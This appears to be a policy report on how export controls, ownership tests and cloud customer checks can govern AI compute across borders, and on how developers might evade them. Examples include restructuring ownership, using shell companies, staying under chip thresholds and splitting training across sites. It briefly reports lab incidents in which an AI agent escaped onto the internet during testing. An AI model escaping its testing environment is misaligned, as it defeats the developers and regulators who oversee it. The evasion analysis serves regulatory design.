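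In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that they had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission had said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

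Some lawyers think the exclusion for testing defeats the case, because both incidents happened during tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Pistillo's memo partly supports this, since a provider of a covered model must deal with systemic risk throughout the model's life, including development before release. The Commission's case is therefore probably strongest for any model the companies also sold in Europe, and weakest for OpenAI's internal one.

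The Act's exclusion for testing doesn't extend to "testing in real world conditions". That phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, so it poorly describes an agent that accidentally escapes onto the internet.

American state laws are clearer about internal use. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The law attaches to anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places heavier duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. It has no express territorial test, so its reach outside California depends on the general limits on state power. New York's RAISE Act attaches to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

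### Where the chips' technology came from

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control goods that foreigners make abroad with American technology. Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes an AI chip for a foreign customer. The rule works in steps:

1. **The product.** The chip must be of a kind that the rule covers. For AI this means chips above certain performance levels, and computers that contain them.
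2. **How the factory made it.** The chip must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, such as a chip design program. Alternatively, the factory's essential equipment must itself be the direct product of American technology.
3. **The destination or customer.** Some versions of the rule cover only certain countries, and others cover only named companies. The version for AI chips covers every destination in the world, a scope that BIS kept in November 2026.
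4. **American jurisdiction.** If the chip meets all these conditions, it is subject to American export regulations, even if it never enters the United States.
5. **The licence.** The seller must then check whether this destination, customer and use require a licence. A sale to an ordinary German company needs none, but a sale to a Malaysian one generally does.

The second step covers almost every advanced chip. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, uses American machines. A foreign chip designer with no American staff would face the same rule if the factory making its chips used those machines.

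### Huawei

The United States had rules of this kind from 1959, but first used one on a large scale against Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. In May 2019 BIS put Huawei on its Entity List, a list of foreign parties that sellers need a licence to supply. The licence requirement covered American goods, and foreign goods if more than 25% of their value was controlled American content. TSMC could still make the chips Huawei designed, because a chip made on American machines contains little American content.

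BIS closed that route in May 2020 by applying the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei had designed and a foreign factory had made with American equipment. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and said it would ship it nothing after mid-September. Huawei could still buy standard chips that other companies had designed, so in August BIS extended the rule to nearly any chip made with American technology if Huawei was a party to the sale.

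Huawei's revenue fell by about 29% in 2021. Part of the fall came from the loss of its Honor phone business, which it sold largely because it couldn't get enough chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, had obeyed an American rule restricting sales to Huawei, a large customer, because it couldn't run its factories without American machines. Seagate, an American company, decided that the rule didn't cover its hard drives, sold Huawei more than 7 million of them, and paid a $300 million penalty in 2023.

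Huawei found other ways to get chips. In 2023 it released a phone with an advanced chip made by SMIC, a Chinese company that owns many American machines. The rule formally covers such a chip, but the Chinese government does not want to enforce it. In 2024 investigators found a TSMC-made part in one of Huawei's AI chips. TSMC had apparently made it for another Chinese customer without knowing where it would end up.

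To escape the rule entirely, an AI developer would have to give up nearly all the best chips. But the rule gives China a strong reason to build its own supply, and each machine that China replaces with its own weakens the rule. Huawei's output was still small next to Nvidia's in 2026.

A more basic gap for oversight is that the rule controls who gets a chip but not what they do with it. A company that rents a chip abroad never receives it, so BIS needed a separate rule on remote access. American export controls also have no category for AI model weights. BIS created one in January 2025 and formally removed it in November 2026.

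### Who does the work

A state can also regulate its own people abroad. In October 2022 the United States required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. The Wall Street Journal found at least 43 American executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Some left their jobs. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

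A government could write a similar rule for its nationals who train dangerous models abroad. To escape it, a developer would have to replace those people, or they would have to give up their citizenship. If the United States adopted such a rule, that could be difficult for a small team that depends on a few American researchers. But the rule would not affect a laboratory with no American staff, and it might force researchers to choose between their employer and their citizenship. It would also be hard to enforce, because a regulator can locate a data centre far more easily than it can find out what one engineer does there.

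### The developer in four countries again

Suppose again that a developer has its headquarters and staff in country A, its parent company in B, its rented chips in C and its users in D. The chips contain technology from country E.

| The rule attaches to | Who can make the rule | How the developer escapes | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | C | Rents chips in another country | Who is using the chips, and why |
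| Home of the developer or parent | A for the developer, B for the parent | Moves the headquarters or the parent | Developers from other countries |
| Market for the product | D | Gives up its customers in D | Models for internal use only |
| Origin of the technology | E | Finds chips made without E's technology | What users do with chips they already have |
| Nationality of the people | Mostly A, if its nationals work there | Replaces those people | Laboratories with other staff |

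If the developer moves its computation out of C, only the first rule stops applying. Location alone is therefore a poor basis for a scheme that must still apply after the computation moves. The market is usually a better basis, because the developer can't move its customers. But if the main danger comes from a model that no customer uses, D has little power over the developer, and A or E would have to act.

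If a law applies when any one of several factors is present, as in the EU Act's Article 2, a developer has to avoid all of them to escape it. Other laws require two factors at once, so avoiding either one is enough. The remote access rule, for example, covers chips with American technology, but only when the customer has a link to a listed country. The second condition makes the rule easier to escape but spares most companies from needing a licence.

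### Objections from international law

A rule attached to any factor except location can lead one state to regulate computation in another's territory. The host state may object that the computation is not the first state's concern. Lawyers discuss the problem partly in terms of comity, the practice of respecting other countries' laws and interests without being strictly obliged to.

The objection is strongest against rules based on technology. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, including equipment made under American licences. The European Community protested that "goods and technology do not have any nationality". A court in The Hague ordered Sensor, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver its goods despite the American ban, so Sensor had to break either the ban or the court order. The administration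 withdrew the measures that November.

The Huawei rule rests on a similar link, yet TSMC complied. The reason probably has more to do with power than with law. In 1982, European governments backed their companies, and some ordered them to fulfil their contracts, an early use of blocking statutes. Taiwan took no such steps on Huawei's behalf.

A developer can also face conflicting duties today. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. If the AI Office asked a Chinese developer for records in Beijing, the developer might have to break either Chinese or EU law. A haven with light rules creates no such conflict, because a developer there is free to carry out the safety tests that another country demands. In *Hartford Fire v. California* (1993), the US Supreme Court let an American competition case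 proceed against London reinsurers. British law permitted their conduct but didn't require it, so they could have obeyed both countries' laws.

American lawyers have also argued over whether a rule must be reasonable. The Restatement (Third) of 1987 treated reasonableness as a limit on a state's power to regulate conduct abroad and listed factors for courts to weigh, such as the link to the regulating state, the importance of the rule and the likelihood of conflict with another state. Under the looser Restatement (Fourth) of 2018, international law requires a genuine connection, and reasonableness is mainly a guide for courts interpreting American statutes. Under either version, the EU has a good case for regulating a chatbot with millions of European users and a much weaker one for regulating an internal model in California that has harmed nobody in Europe. The United States would have to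 explain why a few American machines in a Taiwanese factory justify controlling a sale to a third country.

Supporters of extraterritorial rules can reply that somebody has to regulate conduct that crosses borders, and treaties often don't. In *Jurisdiction Unbound* (2022), the legal scholar Nico Krisch argues that territorial limits have already lost much of their force in areas such as competition and corruption. Several states can have valid claims to jurisdiction over the same business, and much of global governance happens through the rules of the more powerful ones. Treaties leave a similar gap in AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI sets general duties for the states that join it but prescribes no safety tests for advanced models.

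This reply is persuasive about the need for a rule, but it doesn't settle who should write it. Krisch also worries that a few powerful states govern people who have no say in their decisions. Malaysia, for instance, had no vote on the American licence requirement that now covers the chips in its data centres.

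## Finding who is behind a company or an account

A rule that depends on who owns a company works only if somebody can find out who the owner is. Suppose a company registered in Chile orders 10,000 advanced AI chips. Under American export rules, the seller needs a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, but may need none if the parent is Chilean. The order looks the same either way, so the seller has to rely on the company's papers, and the people who set up the company chose what to put in them.

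Lawyers call the person who ultimately owns or controls a company its beneficial owner. When regulators can't identify that person, they are less likely to catch a developer that has moved. In the earlier example, leaving was worthwhile for a developer if its chance of being caught was below 12%. Suppose a regulator with perfect ownership records would catch 40% of the developers that left. If it can identify the owner in only a quarter of cases, the chance drops to 10% and leaving becomes worthwhile.

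### Buying a company without showing a passport

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects countries to make sure that authorities can find out who owns each company. Company-formation agents, who set up companies for a fee, do much of this work and are supposed to ask for proof of identity.

*Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) tested whether the agents really ask who owns a company. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company and keep the owner's name confidential. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 agents in 182 countries, and chose the version of each email at random. In the basic version, the consultant came from a small, rich country with little corruption. Other versions suggested a corrupt official or a financier of terrorism. Some emails mentioned the international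 rules, and some offered to pay extra to avoid them.

In 48% of the replies, the agent didn't ask for proper identification, such as a certified copy of a passport. In 22%, the agent asked for no identity documents. Mentioning the rules didn't make agents more likely to follow them, but offering extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

More surprisingly, agents in tax havens and poorer countries followed the rules more often than agents in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. This is probably because havens had spent years under international pressure to tighten their rules, while American law at the time did not require these agents to identify owners. A regulator that investigated only companies from small islands, and approved those from rich democracies without checking, would have been investigating the wrong companies.

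The experiment is limited because its emails went out more than a decade ago and an agent who asks for no documents in a first reply may still ask later. But a customer needs only one careless agent. If 22% of replies come without any request for documents and agents behave independently, a customer who gets five replies has about a 71% chance of finding at least one such agent.

Few suppliers can rent out 10,000 linked chips, so a developer is less likely to find one that checks its customers carelessly. But the developer can still buy an anonymous company from a careless company-formation agent and use it to sign a contract with a careful cloud provider. The provider will see genuine company papers that name a false owner.

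### Ownership tests and headquarters tests

The best-known ownership test comes from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that runs sanctions. Under its 50 percent rule, a company falls under blocking sanctions if sanctioned parties together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not on a sanctions list. Before 2014, OFAC did not add together the holdings of different sanctioned owners. The rule counts only ownership, but OFAC warns businesses to be careful with companies that a sanctioned person controls in some other way.

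Until September 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not automatically apply its Entity List restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Sellers could therefore supply an unlisted subsidiary without a licence, as long as the goods were not really for the parent. That month BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed parties. It suspended the rule from 10 November 2025, after a trade truce between the United States and China. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2025) provided for the rule to return automatically a year later. It estimated that the pause would reduce licence applications by only 245, though that figure leaves out the work of checking customers who turn out not to need a licence.

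On 9 November 2026, the last day of the rule's pause, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the pause to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. In December 2026 the Entity List therefore still applies mainly to the companies it names.

For AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks instead at where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. It has applied this test to chip sales since November 2023, and the remote access rule extends it to customers who rent, as Morrison Foerster explains. In January 2025 BIS moved the licence requirement for sales into the broader AI Diffusion Rule, and four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule's new parts. Exporters then asked whether the old requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement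 of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it did.

The May guidance lets "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they already have until BIS decides otherwise. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, point out that BIS did not define the term, and advise sellers to investigate each customer's corporate structure as well as its address.

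The guidance doesn't define a headquarters either. Alibaba is easy to classify because its head office is in Hangzhou, even though its listed parent is a Cayman Islands company. A company with directors in Shanghai, engineers in Singapore and a registered office in the Caribbean would be much harder to classify.

### Two listed owners with 30% and 25%

Suppose two companies on the Entity List own 30% and 25% of a holding company, and unlisted investors own the rest. The holding company owns 60% of a cloud company. If the law covered only companies with a single listed owner holding at least 50%, it would cover neither the holding company nor the cloud company.

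OFAC's rule and the Affiliates Rule add the two stakes together. The total is 55%, so the holding company is restricted. Its full 60% stake in the cloud company then counts as restricted ownership, so the cloud company is restricted too. OFAC does not multiply 55% by 60%, which would give only 33%.

Now suppose the larger listed owner sells 6% of the holding company to an outsider. The listed owners' total falls to 49%, so the holding company is no longer restricted. Its stake in the cloud company no longer counts, and restricted ownership of the cloud company falls from 60% to zero. If the holding company is worth $200 million, the seller also receives $12 million. Selling 5% would not be enough, because exactly 50% still counts, and selling to the other listed owner would leave the total unchanged.

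The listed owners could also keep their power after the sale by contract, for example by having the buyer agree to vote as they direct. Neither American 50% test counts such an agreement. British sanctions law does, because it also applies where a sanctioned person could be expected to get a company run as they wish. The table compares the results for the holding company, treating the listed owners as sanctioned under each kind of test.

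| What the listed owners do | One owner must hold 50% | Holdings added together | Ownership or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 30% and 25% | Free | Restricted (55%) | Restricted if they act together |
| Sell 6% to an outsider | Free | Free (49%) | Free unless they keep control |
| Sell 6%, but direct the buyer's votes | Free | Free (49%) | Restricted |
| Pretend to sell 6% to a friend who holds it for them | Free | Restricted (55%), though the papers show 49% | Restricted, but hard to prove |

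A control test is harder to escape than an ownership test, but also harder to apply. A chip seller can add up ownership percentages, but it can't see a private agreement between shareholders. A control test can also be too broad. In 2023 the English Court of Appeal acknowledged that, on a literal reading of the British test, President Putin might control every company in Russia. The same reading could apply to the Chinese government and every company in China, which would make an ownership test largely redundant.

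### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia servers, shows how long it can take to find out who is behind a customer. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Another Singapore company, Swiftdata, owns it. Liang went to Swiftdata's registered address and found an interior design firm there (*Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*, 2026). Cheong and Liang (2026) report in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* that Megaspeed's own office showed no signs of activity in October 2025. An odd address would have been a good reason for a seller to ask more questions, though it is not evidence of a crime.

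C4ADS, the group that traced smuggled chips, found that executive Alice Huang became Megaspeed's controlling shareholder in March 2023. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, according to The Business Times' *Suspected Chinese spy Alice Huang left Megaspeed in August 2025, firm says* (2026). The suspicion that she is a spy is an allegation that no court has upheld.

In a joint statement, the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Singapore is still conducting its own, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

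In late November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed, Swiftdata and five other companies on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that anyone had proved diversion. Bot Mutiny also found no report of criminal charges.

Other claims remain allegations. Senator Cotton (2025), drawing on a New York Times investigation, called Megaspeed a spin-off of a company owned by the Chinese government and wrote that its executives were mostly based in China. He identified a Singaporean living in Shanghai as its new chief executive. Megaspeed has hired lawyers for an internal investigation and says verifiable evidence does not support the reports about its business. One of the other listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba denies that Apex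 ever diverted restricted chips.

Whether Megaspeed's suppliers needed licences depends largely on where the company was really headquartered when it bought the servers. If its managers ran it from Shanghai, the suppliers probably needed licences from November 2023 onward. If they ran it from Singapore, the headquarters test would not have applied unless Megaspeed had a parent company in China. Even if C4ADS is right about Huang's stake, the stake doesn't establish that Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, because the May guidance refers to an ultimate parent *company*. If a Chinese citizen owns a business through a Singapore holding company, its parent could be Singaporean on paper.

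The suspended Affiliates Rule would automatically extend the list's restrictions to any unlisted subsidiary in which Megaspeed owned at least half. Cheong and Liang report that Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in 2024. Three of the seven companies BIS named are Megaspeed itself, its owner and Apex, so at most four are among those subsidiaries. At least three subsidiaries, if they still exist, are therefore missing from the list.

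### Registers of owners

An official register of beneficial owners could make such inquiries faster. The United States nearly had one under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned them. The Treasury expected reports from more than 32 million companies, but in March 2025, after a series of court challenges, it exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business in an American state still had to report. The Treasury estimated that there were roughly 12,000 of them, and they did not have to name their American owners.

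The EU required national registers of companies' owners in 2015 and opened them to the public in 2018. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that public access violated the owners' rights to privacy and data protection, and several countries closed their registers to the public. Under a 2024 directive, authorities keep full access, while journalists, campaigners and others must show a legitimate interest. A regulator in the EU can therefore usually look up an owner, but a foreign chip seller may find it harder.

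Registers also have thresholds. From July 2027, an EU regulation will define an ownership stake as 25% or more, while older rules generally required more than 25%. If two people owned 30% and 25% of a company, only the first would count as an owner under the older threshold. Five people with 20% each would not count even under the new one, unless they controlled the company in some other way. The EU regulation also multiplies stakes along a chain of companies, which OFAC does not, so an investor can count as an owner under one set of rules but not the other.

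Singapore requires companies to report who controls them, but it shares the information only with public authorities. The Singaporean police could presumably look up Swiftdata's controllers in minutes, but Nvidia would have had to ask Megaspeed who controlled it and decide whether to believe the answer.

When a company register is poor, a chip regulator can require customers to prove who owns them. The Affiliates Rule partly does this by requiring a seller to get a licence if it knows that a customer has a listed owner but can't work out the size of the owner's stake. A stricter rule could bar chip sales to any company that won't name its owners. This would work better for chip buyers than for companies in general, because there are far fewer large chip buyers than small businesses.

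### Anthropic's rule for its customers

AI companies can set their own ownership tests. In September 2025 Anthropic barred organisations controlled by countries where it does not offer its products, such as China, wherever those organisations operate. The ban includes companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. Anthropic explained that companies based there could use foreign subsidiaries to get its models, and that their governments could force them to share data.

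This combines an ownership test with a headquarters test. If the two owners with 30% and 25% were Chinese companies not on any American list, OFAC's rule and the Affiliates Rule would not apply, but Anthropic's would. After the sale of 6%, Chinese companies would no longer own a majority of the customer, but Anthropic could still refuse it under its broader wording about control. A private company can also refuse a customer on suspicion, without having to prove anything in court.

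However, Anthropic's rule applies only to its own products, and Anthropic still has to work out who is behind each account. An ownership test does little against a customer who never mentions the company behind the account. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. These accounts were much cheaper to set up than a Singapore holding company.

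### Manus after the move to Singapore

Manus had already moved from China to Singapore when Meta bought it, but Beijing blocked the purchase. *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that three early investors, HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent, then joined a plan to buy the company back, and that Manus considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In August 2026 Manus announced that it was becoming independent again, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

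A test based on the place of registration would have stopped applying to Manus as soon as it became a Singapore company. The headquarters test is harder to avoid, because Manus had to move its management and lay off staff in China. But a company can still avoid it by actually moving its headquarters, as Manus seems to have done.

The ultimate-parent test still applies after a move if a Chinese company stays at the top of the ownership chain. But a start-up owned by its founders and several investment funds may have no parent company. Anthropic's majority test has a similar weakness because it counts shares owned by companies, not those owned by founders. Only Anthropic's broader wording about control might still cover such a start-up.

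Any test based on the current owner or headquarters would have failed when Meta bought Manus and became its American parent. The same product could have counted as Chinese in early 2025, Singaporean that autumn and American by New Year, and a buyback could have made it Chinese again. China kept its power over the deal throughout these changes, and that power didn't depend on Chinese shareholders owning half of Manus.

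American tax law offers a sturdier approach. Since 2004, if an American company reorganizes under a new foreign parent and its old shareholders end up owning at least 80% of that parent, the tax authorities generally treat the parent as American. The main exception is for groups with substantial business in the new country. An AI regulator could likewise ignore a change of legal seat for, say, three years if the owners stay the same. Under that rule, Manus would probably still have counted as Chinese after it moved to Singapore, but not after Meta bought it.

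Such a rule would be unfair to founders who leave a country to cut ties with its government. Companies could also avoid it with some planning. If the old shareholders owned everything, they could get below 80% by selling 21% to a new investor, which is about what many start-ups sell in a single funding round.

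## Making cloud providers and chip sellers apply the rule

A government that adopts an ownership or headquarters test can't question every data centre customer in the world itself, and in most countries its officials have no power to. The firms that sell chips and rent out computing power already deal with these customers, so the government can order them to check each one and refuse those the rule excludes. Banks have worked this way for decades under know-your-customer (KYC) duties, which require them to establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it. The United States extended the approach to foreign banks with FATCA, a 2010 law that made them report their American customers.

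Making intermediaries apply the rule should, in theory, work well for AI compute. Five American companies own most of the world's supply and Nvidia makes most of the chips, so a regulator would have far fewer intermediaries to supervise than a banking regulator does.

### Customer checks for compute

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed such a duty at a time when American cloud companies did not have to verify who was renting their AI chips. The proposal has four parts:

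1. **A threshold.** The duty would start at a total number of operations, which providers can work out from the chip-hours on their bills. The government would revise the number as training methods improve.
2. **Duties for providers.** They would identify large customers, look for fraud, keep records, and report customers that match a high-risk profile.
3. **A competent office.** The Commerce Department would hire people who could design the scheme with industry and enforce it.
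4. **Foreign partners.** Other countries would adopt similar rules, so that customers couldn't simply switch to a provider abroad.

Egan and Heim mainly argued that a cloud provider keeps control that a chip seller gives up. Once a chip has left the country, the seller can't take it back or decide what the buyer does with it. A cloud provider can see how much compute each customer uses and can cut the customer off the same day. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers. They thought a ban would reduce American companies' market share and push Chinese developers towards other suppliers. They preferred to restrict the large customers that cause concern and leave small ones alone.

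Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed a bigger role for providers a year later in *Governing Through the Cloud*. Besides keeping records and refusing customers, providers would protect the models on their machines from theft and help verify what customers do there. President Biden's 2023 order sought only customer checks and reports from providers. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

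Banks can also fail to carry out these duties. TD Bank admitted in 2024 that its American business had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for about six years, during which three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. It paid about $3 billion in penalties. The bank had an incentive to monitor less because monitoring cost money and its customers brought in revenue. A cloud provider has the same incentive, and it may be stronger if one customer supplies most of its revenue, as ByteDance reportedly does for DayOne.

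The intermediary's location also matters because it affects whether the regulator can check compliance. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider licences for selling some advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to customers in China. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) require the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use. Sellers may ship at most half as much of a product to China and Macau as they ship to customers in the United States, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves. BIS can count shipments and read laboratory reports at home, but it depends on a company in China to turn away other Chinese users and has little means of finding out if the company doesn't.

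### From selling a chip to renting it out

In 2009 BIS gave the opinion that renting out computing power was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese developers could therefore lawfully rent chips in Malaysia. The remote access rule of November 2026 narrows that opinion. It applies to the supply of the chips and requires the supplier to ask who will use them.

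Suppose a company in Chile orders 2,000 H100s for a new data centre and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a developer in Beijing. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone with "knowledge" of the plan needs a licence to export the chips, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a country. As with chip sales, the rule depends on where the developer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS will decide each application on its merits.

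Under American export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a seller deliberately ignores the facts. If the Chilean company's business plan names the Beijing developer as its main tenant, a seller that declines to read the plan could still be liable. BIS also expects sellers, data centres and chip factories to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries.

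The licence requirement starts when the data centre provides more than 12 million TPP in total to such customers. The Beijing developer's 1,000 H100s exceed that limit at 15.8 million TPP, while 700 would stay under it at 11.1 million. The supplier can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server because, according to Morrison Foerster, the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small American share doesn't apply.

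Because an operator might split the 1,000 chips between two buildings, BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough for facilities to count as linked. An operator with sites in several countries may therefore have to count the chips at all of them together, or keep its Chinese customers' work on separate machines.

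The rule depends on what the seller knew at the time of the sale, when the Chilean company may have had no Chinese customers. If the company later rents 1,000 chips to the Beijing developer, it needs a licence itself, because American export rules treat a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer. This requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, even if they took no part in the original purchase.

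Data centres that already had such customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days to get a licence to keep serving them. AIAIAI.FYI gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. Operators that miss it "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company that wants next year's chips, but much less so if it already has all the chips it needs. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect can still arrive until 21 December 2026, subject to conditions.

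The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, because BIS thinks they pose less of a threat to national security. This exemption may turn out to be large, since ByteDance runs some of the world's biggest recommender systems and is also the main customer for billions of dollars of hardware in Malaysia. The same chips can rank videos and train a language model, so a provider would have to know what its customer is running to tell whether the exemption applies. Heim and colleagues thought a provider could probably tell training from inference, but that would not be enough to identify an exempt system, because recommender systems also need training.

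### Five countries and their governments

BIS went further for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, requiring a licence for advanced chips whoever the final user is. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need the licence if the supplier reports the deals, which happens monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one, which gives the host governments a reason to resent the rule.

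The rule also puts pressure on those governments directly. BIS says it will look for countries that tolerate evasion, which could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system. It could also put foreign companies and individuals on the Entity List or temporarily bar them from receiving American exports. This could be awkward for Malaysia, whose minister has said that it lacks proper records of who is buying the chips, because Washington might find it hard to tell whether a government is tolerating evasion or is unable to detect it.

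Chip factories have a similar checking role. They must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres unless the evidence shows otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer is in a country that needs a licence. The TSMC part that ended up in a Huawei chip shows why BIS wants factories to ask more questions.

### How much training fits under the threshold

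An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so 758 of them stay just below 12 million and one more goes over. The time they need for a training run is

time = operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation).

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, the 758 chips would perform about 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second. They would need just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and more than ten years to reach California's 10^26.

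| Chips | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s, 16-bit | 1.1 years | 10.6 years |
| 758 H100s, 8-bit | 6 months | 5.3 years |
| 5,000 H100s, 16-bit | 2 months | 1.6 years |
| 30,000 H100s, 16-bit | 10 days | 3 months |

The 8-bit row is faster because an H100 can perform twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, while its TPP stays the same. A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers can therefore do about twice as many operations under the same limit.

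Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that at current rates of progress a training run longer than about four and a half months makes little sense, because a rival could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. In that time, 758 H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model, released in December 2024. Under the rule, a Chinese developer could therefore use that much computation abroad to train a model without anyone needing a licence. With newer methods, the model would probably be better than V3.

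A leading model in 2026 may need less computation than many people assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A law whose only test was a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss models like these. BIS's limit on chips would still catch them, because a developer would need about 10,700 H100s, or 14 times the limit, to perform even 5 × 10^25 operations in four and a half months.

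The limit will become looser as methods improve. Rahman uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 5 × 10^25 operations today would take about 5.6 × 10^24 in two years, which 758 H100s could perform in seven months. BIS could lower the threshold, but the rule would then cover more ordinary businesses. Inflation has had the opposite effect on the rule that American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, making it much stricter. That limit dates from the 1970s, and banks now file around 20 million of these reports a year. Because a fixed limit can become looser or stricter over time, Egan and Heim were right to ask for a threshold that the government reviews regularly.

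### Splitting a training run between sites

A developer could also rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated providers and train one model on all of them. The clause on linked data centres works best when a single operator runs all the sites and can count its own chips. Here, the customer's software would link the sites. Lawyers could argue about whether that makes the data centres "linked", but each provider might not know that the others were involved.

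Until recently, splitting training across separate sites was impractical because the chips ordinarily exchange their results after every step, over connections that carry 400 gigabits a second or more. In a newer family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. Rahman finds that this could work with less than 100 megabits a second, which many homes have.

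Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much computation is wasted when training is spread across scattered sites. The largest loss usually comes from averaging copies of the model that have diverged, which can waste 10% to 85% of the computation. Small sites also have too little memory for the largest models, so the developer has to train a smaller model on more data than would be ideal.

Rahman tested a much stricter limit than BIS's, with no more than 16 H100s' worth of chips at any site, and allowed the developer up to two years. Exceeding 10^25 operations required about $31 million of hardware, roughly three times the cost of doing it in one place. Exceeding 10^26 required $3.8 billion, and the result was only as good as a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10^25 operations in a single data centre. A limit that low would therefore make training a leading model in secret too expensive for most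 developers.

BIS's limit is about 47 times higher, so a developer would need far fewer sites and would waste less computation by splitting the work. Eleven sites with 758 H100s each could perform 10^26 operations in a year if splitting wasted no computation. If it wasted half, the developer would need 22 sites. A large company could rent from 22 providers, though it would be inconvenient.

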